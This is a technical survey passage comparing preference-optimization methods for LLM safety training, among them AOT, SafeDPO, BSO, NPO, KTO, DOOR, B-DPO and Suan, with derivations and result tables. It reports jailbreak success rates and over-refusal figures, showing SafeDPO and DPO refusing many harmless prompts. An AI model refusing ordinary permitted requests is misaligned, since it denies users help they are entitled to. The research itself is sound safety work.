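*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that appears to cover the whole tail at once. DPO trains the model to give each preferred response a higher log-ratio than its dispreferred partner. Alignment via optimal transport (AOT) instead compares all the preferred responses, as a group, with all the dispreferred ones. It aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means every quantile of the preferred group's log-ratios is at least as high as the same quantile of the dispreferred group's. The preferred group's CVaR is then also at least as high at every level.

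The calculation is simple. For each batch, training software sorts the $n$ preferred log-ratios from lowest to highest, does the same for the dispreferred ones, and compares the two lists position by position:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AOT}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big),\qquad h(z)=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta z}\big).$$

Here $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the sorted log-ratios. The method doesn't require two responses to the same prompt, so it also works on datasets that only label individual responses as good or bad. As *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, the transport problem is a relaxation of dominance, so a low loss does not guarantee dominance.

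Without sorting, the AOT loss on paired data is the standard DPO loss. Optimal transport theory shows that, because $h$ is convex, sorting gives the lowest total loss of any way to match the two lists. The AOT loss on a batch is therefore never higher than the DPO loss, which makes AOT the more lenient of the two, even though dominance sounds more demanding than DPO's condition.

Suppose a batch contains two pairs. In a harmless pair, the preferred response has a log-ratio of 4 and the dispreferred one has 1. In a safety pair, the preferred response has 2 and the dangerous one has 3, so the model ranks them wrongly. AOT sorts the preferred and dispreferred log-ratios separately, then compares 2 with 1 and 4 with 3, so dominance holds. At $\beta=1$, DPO gives 94 per cent of its gradient weight to the safety pair, while AOT weights both of its comparisons equally. Good results on one prompt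 can therefore hide a bad ranking on another. Sorting also compares log-ratios across prompts, although log-ratios match rewards only up to a constant that varies with the prompt.

In the four-part scheme, AOT acts on the training pairs, but it can change the optimum even for a fully flexible model. For example, if a single prompt has two responses and 80 per cent of annotators prefer the first, sorting cancels the 20 per cent of dissenting labels against an equal number of majority labels, and all the remaining comparisons favour the first response. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so the optimum is complete certainty. Dr. DPO has the same optimum at its default setting.

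Melnyk and colleagues also describe a version for paired data. It lists how strongly the trained model favours each preferred response over its partner, makes the same list for the reference policy, and compares the two lists after sorting each. Without sorting, this version would also be standard DPO.

The AOT experiments used Merlinite-7B, a small open chat model, and more than 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, the unpaired version of AOT scored 31.3 per cent and the paired version 29.9, compared with 27.4 for standard DPO, 27.7 for IPO and 17.1 for the model before this training. Results on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning were close to DPO's. Larger batches improved AOT's AlpacaEval results, but memory limited batches to 35 samples per processor. In a batch of 35, the lowest value represents about 3 per cent of responses, so the loss cannot isolate a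 rarer tail.

The training data also included BeaverTails, a safety dataset with one scored response per prompt. Melnyk and colleagues added up each response's scores for qualities such as safety and helpfulness, then labelled responses with above-median totals as preferred. An unsafe response could therefore count as preferred if its other scores were high enough. Their main evaluations measure general ability, not harmful output, and they caution that AOT alone is not enough to make a model safe.

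## SafeDPO: a larger margin when one response is unsafe

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026; not the DPO-PRO team) gives safety absolute priority over helpfulness, unlike the labels in AOT's training data. It makes two changes to standard DPO. It reverses pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and it requires a larger margin whenever one response is safe and the other unsafe. The method trains on ordinary helpfulness preferences and a yes-or-no safety label for each response, without a reward or cost model.

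### A hard limit on unsafe responses

SafeDPO starts from a stricter problem than SACPO and RSA, which limit only average harm:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every response that }\pi\text{ can produce}.$$

A response is unsafe if its hidden cost $c$ is above zero. The optimum is the standard DPO policy with all unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. The ordinary objective has the same optimum if every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity. An annotator with that reward would always choose a safe response over an unsafe one, so Kim and colleagues edit the dataset to match:

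| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the two responses |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the pair |

Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe loses data where it matters most, on prompts that the reference policy usually answers unsafely. If the policy answers a prompt unsafely 95 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of random pairs for that prompt are discarded. The model also never learns which of two unsafe responses is worse. The preprint of *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) kept these pairs and ranked the two responses in each by helpfulness. Most of the result tables are identical in the two versions of the paper, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

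Kim and colleagues prove that a large finite penalty $C$ on unsafe responses comes as close as desired to the hard limit. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta$ on every prompt. To keep the total probability of unsafe responses below $\epsilon$, it is enough that

$$C\ge r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

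With $\beta=0.1$, rewards spanning 10 points and $\delta=0.01$, a penalty of 11.8 keeps the probability of an unsafe response below one in a million. Two further theorems state that the edited dataset gives the correct loss for the infinite penalty and that the extra margin does not change the optimum. All three results describe exact optimisation. A language model gives every text a positive probability, so it can approach the hard-constrained optimum but never reach it.

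### What the margin does

Let $h$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let $u$ be the margin inside the sigmoid of standard DPO. SafeDPO's loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u-\Delta\,(h_l-h_w)\big),\qquad \Delta\ge 0 .$$

The extra margin $\Delta$ disappears if both responses are safe. On mixed pairs, its effect depends on whether the safe response always wins.

Suppose first that a developer adds the margin without swapping any pairs, and that a share $p$ of annotators prefer the safe response. Measure $u$ from the safe response to the unsafe one. Each vote for the safe response contributes $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$ to the loss, and each vote for the unsafe one contributes $-\log\sigma(\Delta-u)$. The average is smallest when $\sigma(u-\Delta)=p$, so the best gap between the two log-ratios is

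$$s(y_{\text{safe}})-s(y_{\text{unsafe}})=\frac{\operatorname{logit}p+\Delta}{\beta},\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The margin multiplies the odds of the unsafe response by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. The implied reward is $r-\Delta h$, which is the annotators' reward $r$ minus a fixed penalty $\Delta$ for unsafe responses.

After the swap, the safe response is always preferred, so $p=1$ and the ideal gap is infinite with or without the margin. The margin changes the pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(\Delta-u)$. Without a margin, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when $u$ reaches 2.9. With $\Delta=10$, it starts at almost exactly 1 and falls to 0.05 only when $u$ reaches 12.9. Training therefore pushes the two responses apart faster and for longer.

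The table gives the probability of the unsafe response when the reference policy gives each response half the time and $\beta=1$:

| Labels | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer the safe response, at the optimum | 20% | 3.3% | 0.001% |
| 30% prefer the safe response, at the optimum | 70% | 24% | 0.01% |
| Safe response always wins, at the optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe response always wins, when the weight has fallen to 0.05 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.0002% |

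Mistakes in the safety labels make the optimum finite again. If 2 per cent of otherwise similar mixed pairs have their safety labels swapped, the best value of $u$ is 3.9 without a margin and 13.9 with $\Delta=10$. The theorem that $\Delta$ leaves the optimum unchanged therefore requires error-free labels. On the mislabelled pairs, the margin pushes the model towards the unsafe response with nearly full weight.

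### A fixed penalty for harm

The margin is pessimistic in that it treats every unsafe response as worse than the annotators' preferences imply. With an infinite penalty, the mean, CVaR and entropic risk of any policy that can produce an unsafe response are all minus infinity, so no risk measure could make the objective more cautious about unsafe responses.

This caution comes from the reward assigned to harm, and the objective still averages over the policy's outputs. With a finite penalty, cutting the rate of unsafe answers from 2 per cent to 1 per cent improves the objective as much as cutting it from 50 to 49. The loss has no term that estimates how often the trained model will produce harm or measures how bad its worst outputs are.

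The penalty also doesn't depend on how harmful an unsafe response is. Suppose a prompt has two unsafe responses that are equally likely under the reference policy: an insult with a helpfulness reward of 0 and working instructions for a weapon with a reward of 2. The margin lowers both rewards by $\Delta$, so at $\beta=1$ the instructions remain 7.4 times as likely as the insult for every finite $\Delta$.

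*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate adaptive margin for each category of harm, because a single safety score can leave a minority of categories relatively unsafe.

### Experiments with SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K to make the reference policy, then trained it with SafeDPO, using $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=10$. They compared SafeDPO with three versions of standard DPO, which used helpfulness labels, safety labels, or only the helpfulness pairs whose preferred response was safe. They also compared it with SACPO and P-SACPO, using models that the SACPO team had released.

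A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale with the reference policy at 0 and standard DPO trained on helpfulness labels at 10. A cost model and GPT-4 separately judged whether responses to about 800 prompts were safe. XSTest, a benchmark that tests for excessive caution, supplied harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe, cost model (%) | Safe, GPT-4 (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
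|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 45.5 | 53.0 | not tested |
| Standard DPO, helpfulness labels | 10 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 0 |
| Standard DPO, safety labels | 0.5 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 4.0 |
| Standard DPO, safe preferred responses only | 9.1 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 0.4 |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 3.2 |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6 | 96.1 | 2.4 |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 1.2 |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 12.4 |

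SafeDPO produced far fewer unsafe responses than any version of standard DPO. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain so large a gap, although Kim and colleagues repeated only the SafeDPO and Safe RLHF training with several seeds. Across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated 95.5 to 97.9 per cent of SafeDPO's responses safe. Training took about 23 minutes with SafeDPO, compared with almost 10 hours with Safe RLHF.

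GPT-4 judged none of the 800 responses unsafe, but that result is compatible with a true unsafe rate of almost 0.4 per cent, and the cost model classified 25 of the same responses as unsafe. The paper's safe-or-unsafe counts and average harmlessness scores also don't measure how severe the worst responses are.

How much helpfulness SafeDPO loses depends on how one treats harmful requests. Five human annotators judged 94 per cent of its answers safe, up from 43 per cent for the reference policy, but the share they judged helpful fell from 87 to 50 per cent. They were told to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, which means much of this drop reflects refusals that a developer would want. A clearer drawback is that SafeDPO fully or partly refused about one in eight harmless prompts on XSTest, three times the rate of standard DPO trained on safety labels.

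When Kim and colleagues varied $\Delta$ from 0 to 20, the share of safe responses stayed high. Even with no margin, SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF, so the swap accounts for much of the improvement. Helpfulness deteriorated at $\Delta=50$. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the gradient weights, which stay near 1 on mixed pairs when the margin is very large, so training keeps suppressing unsafe responses at full strength. They recommend setting $\Delta$ no higher than 10.

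They also added the margin to the three versions of standard DPO, without swapping or discarding pairs:

| Standard DPO trained on | Safe, $\Delta=0$ (%) | Safe, $\Delta=10$ (%) | Helpfulness, $\Delta=0$ | Helpfulness, $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6 | 51.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Safety labels | 76.8 | 93.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Safe preferred responses only | 50.5 | 62.1 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

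Kim and colleagues describe these gains as modest and conclude that a margin alone is not enough. That is fair for the helpfulness labels, but with safety labels the margin removed nearly three quarters of the unsafe responses and made the model more helpful. A developer who already has safety comparisons could get most of SafeDPO's advantage by adding one term to standard DPO.

With helpfulness labels, training fell far short of the theoretical optimum. With $\Delta=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by $e^{-100}$, which would practically eliminate it, but the measured odds fell by only about 40 per cent. Part of the reason is that each pair has only one recorded label. When annotators preferred the unsafe response, the margin cuts the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. SafeDPO swaps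 the labels so that the safe response is preferred, and gives the pair almost full weight.

A later comparison did not reproduce SafeDPO's lead over standard DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), whose paper *Suan* proposes a rival method, trained models from several open families on PKU-SafeRLHF. Standard DPO and SafeDPO both reached the top level of harmlessness, but both also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. Standard DPO presumably used safety labels here, since helpfulness labels made the model less safe in Kim and colleagues' tests. Both methods also lowered the probability of the preferred responses during training, an effect called likelihood displacement.

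### The BSO criticism

In May 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues objected in *BSO* that SafeDPO's margin was a heuristic that did not follow from its objective. This is accurate, since Kim and colleagues introduced the margin because a wider gap should make unsafe responses less likely, then argued that it would not change the optimum. They do not seem to have published a reply.

Nguyen and colleagues derive the margin from a finite penalty $C$, which makes the reward $r-Ch$. For each pair, the annotators' preferences define a ratio: the probability that they would choose the dispreferred response, divided by the probability that they would choose the preferred one. The model's version of this ratio is

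$$R=\exp\big(-u-C\,(h_w-h_l)\big).$$

If the two ratios agree on every possible pair, the trained policy is optimal for $r-Ch$. Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) trains the model to make them agree. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which takes a convex function $\phi$ and compares its value at one number with a straight-line estimate made from another. The annotators' ratio is unknown, but it drops out of the part of the divergence that depends on the model, which leaves the loss

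$$\phi'(R)\,R-\phi(R)-\phi'(1/R).$$

For one choice of $\phi$ this equals $\log(1+R)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta=C$.

The derivation applies to the annotators' original labels, where the margin acts as a penalty, so it does not explain the margin in SafeDPO, which swaps the pairs first. Nguyen and colleagues found that a large $C$ made training unstable, so BSO's practical algorithm swaps and discards pairs by SafeDPO's rules and then adds a smaller $C$. After the swap, the safe response is always the preferred one, so the ideal gap is infinite and $C$ no longer sets its size. Kim and colleagues had in effect already tested the loss that the derivation supports, when they added a margin to standard DPO on helpfulness labels. With that loss, 52 per cent of responses were safe, compared with 97 per cent for SafeDPO.

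BSO's experiments use a different $\phi$, which gives each pair the gradient weight

$$W(R)=\tfrac14\big(R^{1+\lambda}+R^{-\lambda}\big).$$

Nguyen and colleagues chose it to give mixed pairs more influence than in SafeDPO, where the weight never exceeds 1. At their preferred settings, $C=30$ and $\lambda=0.2$, a mixed pair starts with a weight of about $10^{15}$, while a pair of two safe responses starts at 0.5. They limit the size of each update, but if a batch of 16 contains even one mixed pair, the model would at first learn almost nothing from the others.

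The weight also rises again once the model orders a pair correctly by a wide margin. When $u$ is 10 above $C$, a mixed pair has a weight of 1.8, compared with 0.00005 in SafeDPO at the same distance above $\Delta$. The loss has no lower bound on a pair whose label never varies, so training pushes the gap wider with increasing strength. This may be why helpfulness and safety both collapsed when Nguyen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 0.6 and 1.

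Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They report that BSO was more helpful and safer than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF on both models, with a smaller lead on Llama. The language model DeepSeek-V4, acting as judge, also ranked BSO first on Llama. On Qwen, BSO's best setting was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. Nguyen and colleagues searched over $C$ and $\lambda$ for Qwen but report no similar search over SafeDPO's $\Delta$, and they give no results from repeated runs. They did not test standard DPO, so the experiments don't measure how much either method improves on it.

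## Penalties aimed at the harmful response alone

The margins in SafeDPO and BSO widen the gap between a safe response and an unsafe one. Like standard DPO, these methods control only that gap and not the individual probabilities, so both responses can become less likely at once.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.1, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.01. The preferred response's probability has halved, but the harmful one's has fallen tenfold, so at $\beta=1$ the DPO loss improves from 0.69 to 0.18. The 0.19 of probability that the two responses lost has gone to other responses. The loss would also be 0.18 if the preferred response had stayed at 0.2 and the harmful one had fallen to 0.02, or if training had changed them to 0.5 and 0.05.

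Lowering the probability of the preferred response is sometimes correct. In the earlier example of a plain, an excellent and a harmful answer, the ideal policy for mean reward lowers the plain answer's probability from 0.68 to 0.455 because the excellent answer should have more. But if every training pair compares the plain answer with the harmful one, the data provide no evidence that the excellent answer should gain probability.

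### Likelihood displacement

Several teams had noticed that DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and studied which responses become more likely instead. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

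Both kinds appeared in an experiment with one prompt and one-token responses. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

Their explanation starts from how a model scores the next token, which is by comparing a vector for the text so far with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO update moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. This also raises the scores of other tokens whose vectors point that way. In a simplified example, "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5 on a scale of disagreement. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the step between them is −0.5, which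 also leads towards "Yes". The more the two responses have in common, the less of the update points towards the preferred one.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\|h_w\|^2,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses. They trained models on subsets of UltraFeedback with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

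The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model, labelled refusals as better than non-refusals, and used a reward model to break ties. In more than 70 per cent of pairs, both responses were refusals. Although the DPO training was meant only to increase refusals, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on test prompts.

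Refusal rates dropped when training used only pairs of two refusals or only pairs of two non-refusals. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

This result shows a weakness of sampling both responses from the reference policy, as the original DPO procedure does. The better that policy already is at refusing, the more pairs contain two refusals. SafeDPO keeps such pairs and adds no margin to them.

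Later experiments found the displacement again, but not the loss of refusals. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that DPO left safe tokens less likely than in the original model after the opening of a harmful answer. But in both this study and the one by Cherednichenko and Klypa, DPO made models more resistant to most harmful requests. This is probably because their pairs set a safe response against a harmful one, and such pairs tend to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals.

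### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the preferred response from the loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization* (not the Ra-DPO team), designed it for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. For safety training, those texts can be harmful responses. The loss is

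$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb E\big[W\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)^\beta}.$$

The weight $W$ is 1 when training starts and shrinks towards zero as the harmful response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, maximises the ordinary prediction loss on the unwanted text, which is equivalent to keeping $W$ at 1. The negated loss that it minimises has no lower bound, so training continues to penalise a response at full weight even when the model almost never produces it.

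| Probability relative to the reference policy | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One thousandth | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| One ten-billionth | 1 | practically 0 | 0.18 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the downward push on the harmful response weakens only after its probability has fallen by a large factor, but a long response reaches that point quickly. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20 per cent less likely, the whole response becomes about five billion times less likely.

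The NPO loss is minimized when a recorded harmful response has probability zero, which makes its implied reward minus infinity. The loss does not constrain the rewards of other responses. NPO therefore makes displacement unavoidable, because the probability it removes must go to responses that the loss does not include.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors. A Llama-2 chat model first learned all the biographies and then had to forget some. Gradient ascent soon made the model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. When the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining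 data made it do so while largely preserving its other abilities.

Models trained using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred response tended to give that answer to commonsense questions as well. Models trained using NPO together with training on the remaining data still wrote fluent sentences of the same type, but with wrong facts. Unlearning a biography requires this, but the equivalent for a dangerous request would be a confident answer with altered details, which might still do harm.

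### KTO and the weight of undesirable examples

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, also treats responses separately, but it uses good ones as well as bad. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, not pairs. Let $s$ be a response's log-ratio and $z$ an estimate of the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies, which serves as a neutral point. The loss for one response is

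$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(s-z))\big)\ \text{if desirable},\qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z-s))\big)\ \text{if undesirable}.$$

Developers choose the two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. With 9,000 desirable responses and 1,000 undesirable ones, setting $\lambda_U$ to nine times $\lambda_D$ gives both groups the same total weight. A larger $\lambda_U$ strengthens the penalty on undesirable text. Every undesirable response gets the same $\lambda_U$, whether it is rude or dangerous.

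KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Such loss aversion differs from an aversion to tail risk. KTO's S-shaped curve is steepest at the neutral point and flattens in both directions, so its gradient shrinks for an undesirable response that the model has come to favour strongly. At $\beta=1$ and $z=0$, KTO pushes against a harmful response that is 150 times as likely as under the reference policy less than 3 per cent as hard as it would at the neutral point. NPO would push against the same response almost twice as hard as at the start of training. KTO's shrinking gradient protects against wrong labels, as Dr. DPO's weights do, and has the same drawback for rare harms.

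In the TOFU tests, KTO did not make the model meaningfully forget when the target was 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Razin and colleagues leave open whether KTO suffers from likelihood displacement.

### Refusal training combined with unlearning

Dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR) uses NPO to push harmful text down and ordinary supervised training to pull refusals up. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO does too little of the second. Its weight on both responses shrinks as the gap between them grows, even if the gap comes entirely from suppressing the harmful one. In the example where the preferred response falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.17. DOOR avoids this by giving the safe response $y_s$ a loss of its own:

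$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=\mathbb E\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,\,y_{h,<k})-\frac2\beta\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $y_h$ is a harmful response and $y_{h,<k}$ is a prefix of it with random length. The model therefore learns to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. A further loss on ordinary instructions helps preserve its general abilities.

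A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates refusal training on the tokens that matter most, such as "cannot". To calculate each token's weight, it divides the token's probability under a safety-trained model, such as one trained with DPO, by its probability under the reference policy, then raises the ratio to the power $1/\tau$. With $\tau=5$, a token that safety training has made 32 times as likely gets a weight of 2.

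Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with several kinds of jailbreak, meaning an attempt to get around a model's safety training. These are the Llama results, as percentages:

| Training | Success when an answer starts harmfully | Success with optimised prompts | Success over several turns | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
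| Refusal training alone | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| Standard DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 |

Most of the improvement over DPO on harmful openings comes from refusal training, and unlearning adds a smaller gain. Neither helps much against attacks spread over several turns. On Gemma, such attacks succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time against DOOR and 44.6 per cent of the time against DPO.

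The results are also evidence against treating drift from the original model as a risk in general, as Ra-DPO does. W-DOOR drifted furthest on malicious requests and resisted most attacks better than the other methods did.

### Balanced DPO

Balanced DPO (B-DPO) keeps the pair but pulls on its two members with different strengths. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (not the DOOR team), believe that models overfit whichever response they understand better. They measure understanding by mutual information $I$, estimated as the amount by which seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the tokens of the response. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then get the weights

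$$\lambda_w=\frac{2I_l^{\,a}}{I_w^{\,a}+I_l^{\,a}},\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2I_w^{\,a}}{I_w^{\,a}+I_l^{\,a}},$$

with $a=1.5$ in the experiments. The better-understood response gets the smaller weight. A scaling factor keeps the overall weight of each pair the same as in standard DPO.

To support the diagnosis, Zhao and colleagues split PKU-SafeRLHF pairs at the median difference in mutual information and trained standard DPO on each half. For Mistral-7B, the more balanced half produced slightly safer models, by 1.3 points on one safety test and 4 on another, despite a smaller margin during training.

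On unsafe requests, the models studied tended to understand the safe response better, so B-DPO will usually lower the harmful response's likelihood more strongly than it raises the safe one's. If $I_w$ is twice $I_l$, the safe response gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful one 1.48, almost three times as much. This could make likelihood displacement worse, because a fall in the preferred response's likelihood raises the loss less than in standard DPO. The unequal weights also stop the prompt constant from cancelling, so the loss no longer corresponds to a reward function the way standard DPO's does.

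B-DPO did better than standard DPO on every safety test. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 84.0 to 92.0 per cent for Qwen2-7B, from 70.3 to 73.5 for Mistral-7B and from 78.9 to 85.6 for Vicuna-7B. Some of the other differences could be due to chance. One jailbreak test had only 50 prompts, so the difference on Qwen between 80 per cent with B-DPO and 76 with standard DPO is two prompts. On Qwen, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score by 1.3 points and the scaling factor alone by 2.6, but together they raised it by 8.

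### Suan

Suan, which Cherednichenko and Klypa published in September 2026, acts on displacement directly. They argue that training seldom reaches the optimum for which DPO was derived, so developers should design the gradient itself. Their main objection is that the reference policy in DPO's margin does not hold either response in place. Suan takes it out of the margin and puts it in a separate penalty:

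$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

The positive $\tau$ makes the loss easier to satisfy, unlike SafeDPO's margin, which makes it harder. The second term grows as either response's probability moves above or below its reference value, but its pull on each response never exceeds $\beta/2$.

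The table applies five losses to the probabilities from the start of the section. Lower is better within each column. All the losses use $\beta=1$ except Suan's, which uses its recommended settings of $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The B-DPO column assumes that $I_w$ is twice $I_l$ and omits the scaling factor, and the DOOR column omits the harmful openings.

| Preferred | Harmful | Everything else | DPO | NPO | DOOR | B-DPO | Suan |
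|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 (reference) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.169 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 2.49 | 0.05 | 0.097 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.97 | 0.09 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.052 |

DOOR and Suan have their lowest loss where the preferred response gains most. NPO and B-DPO have theirs where it halves.

Suan's penalty also limits how far the harmful response's probability falls. At the exact optimum in this example, the preferred response's probability rises to 0.55, but the harmful one's falls only to 0.036. Standard DPO would keep lowering the harmful response's probability towards zero as long as the label never varied.

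Differences in response length may weaken Suan further. As printed, its first term compares the probabilities of whole responses without accounting for their starting values. A 300-token harmful answer is usually far less likely than a 30-token refusal just because it is longer. Suan would treat such a pair as already solved and barely change the harmful answer's probability.

The experiments are consistent with weaker suppression. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, and over four sets of harmful requests for the first column, their results are:

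| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused (%) | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Standard DPO | 6.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Almost twice as many harmful requests succeeded with Suan as with standard DPO, and Suan did worse in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test, although it has been described as closing the gap with DPO on harmlessness. It does avoid most of DPO's needless refusals, which may be a good trade for an assistant with many ordinary users.

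### Weights within a response

A response can be harmful in one part and harmless in the rest. Alignment-weighted DPO (AW-DPO) separates a model's written reasoning from its final answer. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, first fine-tuned models to reason about safety before answering. In about 15 per cent of the remaining failures, only one of the two parts was harmful. They therefore compute a separate DPO loss for each part and weight it by

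$$w_{\text{reasoning}}=\frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{answer}}},\qquad w_{\text{answer}}=1-w_{\text{reasoning}},$$

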